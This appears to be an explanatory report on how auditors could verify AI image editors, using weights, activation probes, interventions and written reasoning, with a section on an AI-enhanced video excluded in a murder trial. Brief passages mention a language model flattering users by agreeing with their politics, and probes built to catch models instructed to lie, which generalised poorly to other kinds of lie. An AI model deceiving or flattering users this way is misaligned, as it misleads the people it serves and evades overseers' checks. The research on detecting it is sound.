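Access to the weights would remove some of these uncertainties. The auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the weights to detect any later change, and run thousands of scenes without relying on the developer's servers. The auditor could also search for failures systematically by calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Casper and colleagues report that, for vision systems, searches guided in this way are much more effective than unguided ones. For example, the auditor could adjust the pattern on a wallpaper step by step until the service misplaced a shadow. Finding such a pattern would prove that the service can make this kind of error, but failing to find one would not rule the error out.

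Casper and colleagues also argue that activations can provide evidence that a failure won't happen. Their example is a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier can tell a user's politics from the activations, the model is unlikely to adapt its answers to those politics. An auditor of the relighting service might similarly want to rule out that light falls differently when the customer calls the lamp "expensive". But this argument depends on trying sufficiently powerful classifiers, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

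Finding the right information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, though it concerns written questions instead of light. The researchers gave editors a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, and a fixed instruction to complete the task on the card. In Qwen-Image-2.1, a text module reads the instruction and the picture and passes its activations to the image network. When the researchers decoded these activations with the text module's output layer, the start of the correct answer was among the ten most likely continuations for 140 of 150 factual questions, but the editor drew none of those answers.

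Retraining did not make the answers usable. Chu and colleagues trained a LoRA for each task on four editors, which then copied a string printed on the card correctly in 80% to 93% of cases. The editors answered 0% to 2% of arithmetic and factual questions correctly, even on the cards used for training. An auditor who found the answers in the activations would have been wrong to certify that the editor could answer the questions.

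Interventions are better evidence of use, but an auditor can try only a sample of them. If an auditor shifts the encoded position of a lamp in 300 rooms and the shadows move correctly every time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is again 1%, for rooms and changes like those tried. A readout that works on familiar cases can fail on others. Goyal and colleagues trained activation probes to detect lies by large language models that had been instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the probes had an average AUC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds. For some kinds, giving the probe more layers or more training examples made the results worse, perhaps because it learned features peculiar to the original lies. A probe for lamp direction fitted to living rooms could similarly fail in a stairwell.

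A complete account of how an editor computes its pictures would avoid this dependence on samples, but nobody has one for a large editor. Mazur and colleagues traced features in only part of FLUX.1, and Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis of large networks as an open challenge. Even with a complete account, an auditor would need to check it against each new version, since two editors can produce identical pictures from different activations.

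Training data can help an auditor choose test scenes. If it includes the Multi-Illumination photographs, for example, the auditor should not use them as unfamiliar scenes. The auditor can also look for gaps in the data, such as a shortage of rooms with two lamps, and photograph more of those rooms for the test. But the auditor cannot tell from the data alone whether the network learned how light behaves or only how such rooms usually look.

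### Does the picture follow the written reasoning?

Some image systems write text before they draw. According to company documentation cited by Chu and colleagues, a language model revises the prompt for OpenAI's image tool, and Google's Gemini image models always reason in text first. A relighting service might write that the lamp stands to the left of the sofa, so the sofa's shadow should fall to the right. An auditor can compare this statement with the room, but it is useful for the audit only if the picture depends on it.

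The question cards provide evidence that pictures can depend strongly on the text. Given only the card and the fixed instruction, Qwen-Image-2.1 answered none of the questions correctly. When a prompt rewriter first turned the card and the instruction into a detailed prompt, the image model's score rose to 86%. The researchers then deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompts, and the score fell to zero. SenseNova, which reasons in text before it draws, produced a correct picture for 99% of the questions where its written reasoning contained the answer, and for 10% of the rest.

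Other models follow their reasoning much less closely. In *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models that generate both text and images. The prompts described the desired picture indirectly, for instance by telling a story from which the model had to calculate how many objects to show. The models wrote out their reasoning, ending with a refined prompt that described the picture. The researchers compared three ways of generating the image.

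| What the image generator received | Correct images, Bagel | Correct images, UniCoT-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| Original prompt and full reasoning | 17.8% | 23.4% |
| Refined prompt only | 62.6% | 62.0% |

The second and third rows contain the same description, so a generator that followed it reliably should have scored about the same in both. All eight models did better with the refined prompt alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate steps distract the image generator. *GIR-Bench* (2025) has an example in which Bagel's reasoning correctly included the words "I Have a Dream" but its picture showed them wrongly. When the researchers gave Bagel only the expanded prompt from that reasoning, it drew the words correctly.

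In *Thinking in Pictures*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested reasoning and drawing separately on 200 of their puzzles. Giving Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image its own written answer raised its picture score from 59.1 to 66.5 out of 100. A language model's written answer did not help Qwen-Image-Edit, which scored 36.4 with it and 37.3 without it, and a verified answer raised its score only to 39.0. Across the four systems, on between 4.5% and 9.9% of puzzles, the written answer was correct and the system drew a correct picture when given the verified answer, but it drew a wrong picture when it worked from the puzzle directly. An auditor who tested the reasoning and the drawing separately would have passed the system on those puzzles.

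None of these studies tests shadows or reflections. An editor can copy a word into a picture letter by letter, but "the shadow falls to the right" doesn't specify the shadow's exact shape or position. In PICABench, describing the correct result in the instruction hardly improved Qwen-Image-Edit's reflections. The text may therefore influence a relit room less than a question card.

An auditor who could edit the written reasoning could test whether the drawing depends on it by changing "the lamp is on the left" to "the lamp is on the right" and leaving the photograph alone. If the shadows switched sides, the drawing would depend on that sentence. If they stayed where the real lamp would cast them, the image network would be getting the light's position from the photograph, and the written reasoning would not explain the shadows. Closed services seldom allow such changes, but their logs may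 show whether a rewriter supplied the answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes access to such logs as grey-box, which is the level a company typically has when it deploys another firm's model.

### Enhanced video in a murder trial

In 2024, a Washington State court decided whether a jury could rely on opaque image processing. In *State v. Puloka*, prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 bar shooting that a bystander had recorded on a phone. The original ten-second video was already in evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* recounts that the defence also wanted to show an AI-enhanced version, because its expert considered the original blurry and low-resolution.

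On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the video, which the defence had enhanced with commercial software from Topaz Labs. Bloomberg Law reported that nobody had validated the model, that it altered pixels by opaque methods, and that arguing over its reliability could have led to "a time-consuming trial within a trial". He objected that the methods represent "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", according to Gizmodo. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, McCullough held that the software's acceptance among film-makers was not enough, because the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it.

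Enhancement, like relighting, requires the model to infer what the original doesn't show. A sharpened video can look convincing and still be wrong about where someone's hand was, and there is no sharper recording to compare it with. The ruling concerned one program in one trial court, so it does not settle whether a better-tested system would be admissible.

Federal courts have no special rule for such evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting a machine's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the same requirements to that output. It would not have governed *Puloka*, a state case in which the defence called an expert.

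The committee responsible for the rule decided in May 2026 not to recommend it for the time being. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, so a new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. The draft also requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was at least three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at an October meeting still had trouble separating AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As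 Attys, Judges Protest*.

The new draft would leave a limited role for an audit like that of the relighting service. It accepts proof other than an expert's explanation only in exceptional circumstances, although some commenters wanted unbiased validation tests to be enough to establish reliability. The party would also have to show that the system worked reliably on the facts of the case, and a clean result on 300 furnished rooms would be weak evidence that it worked on a blurred phone video of a shooting.
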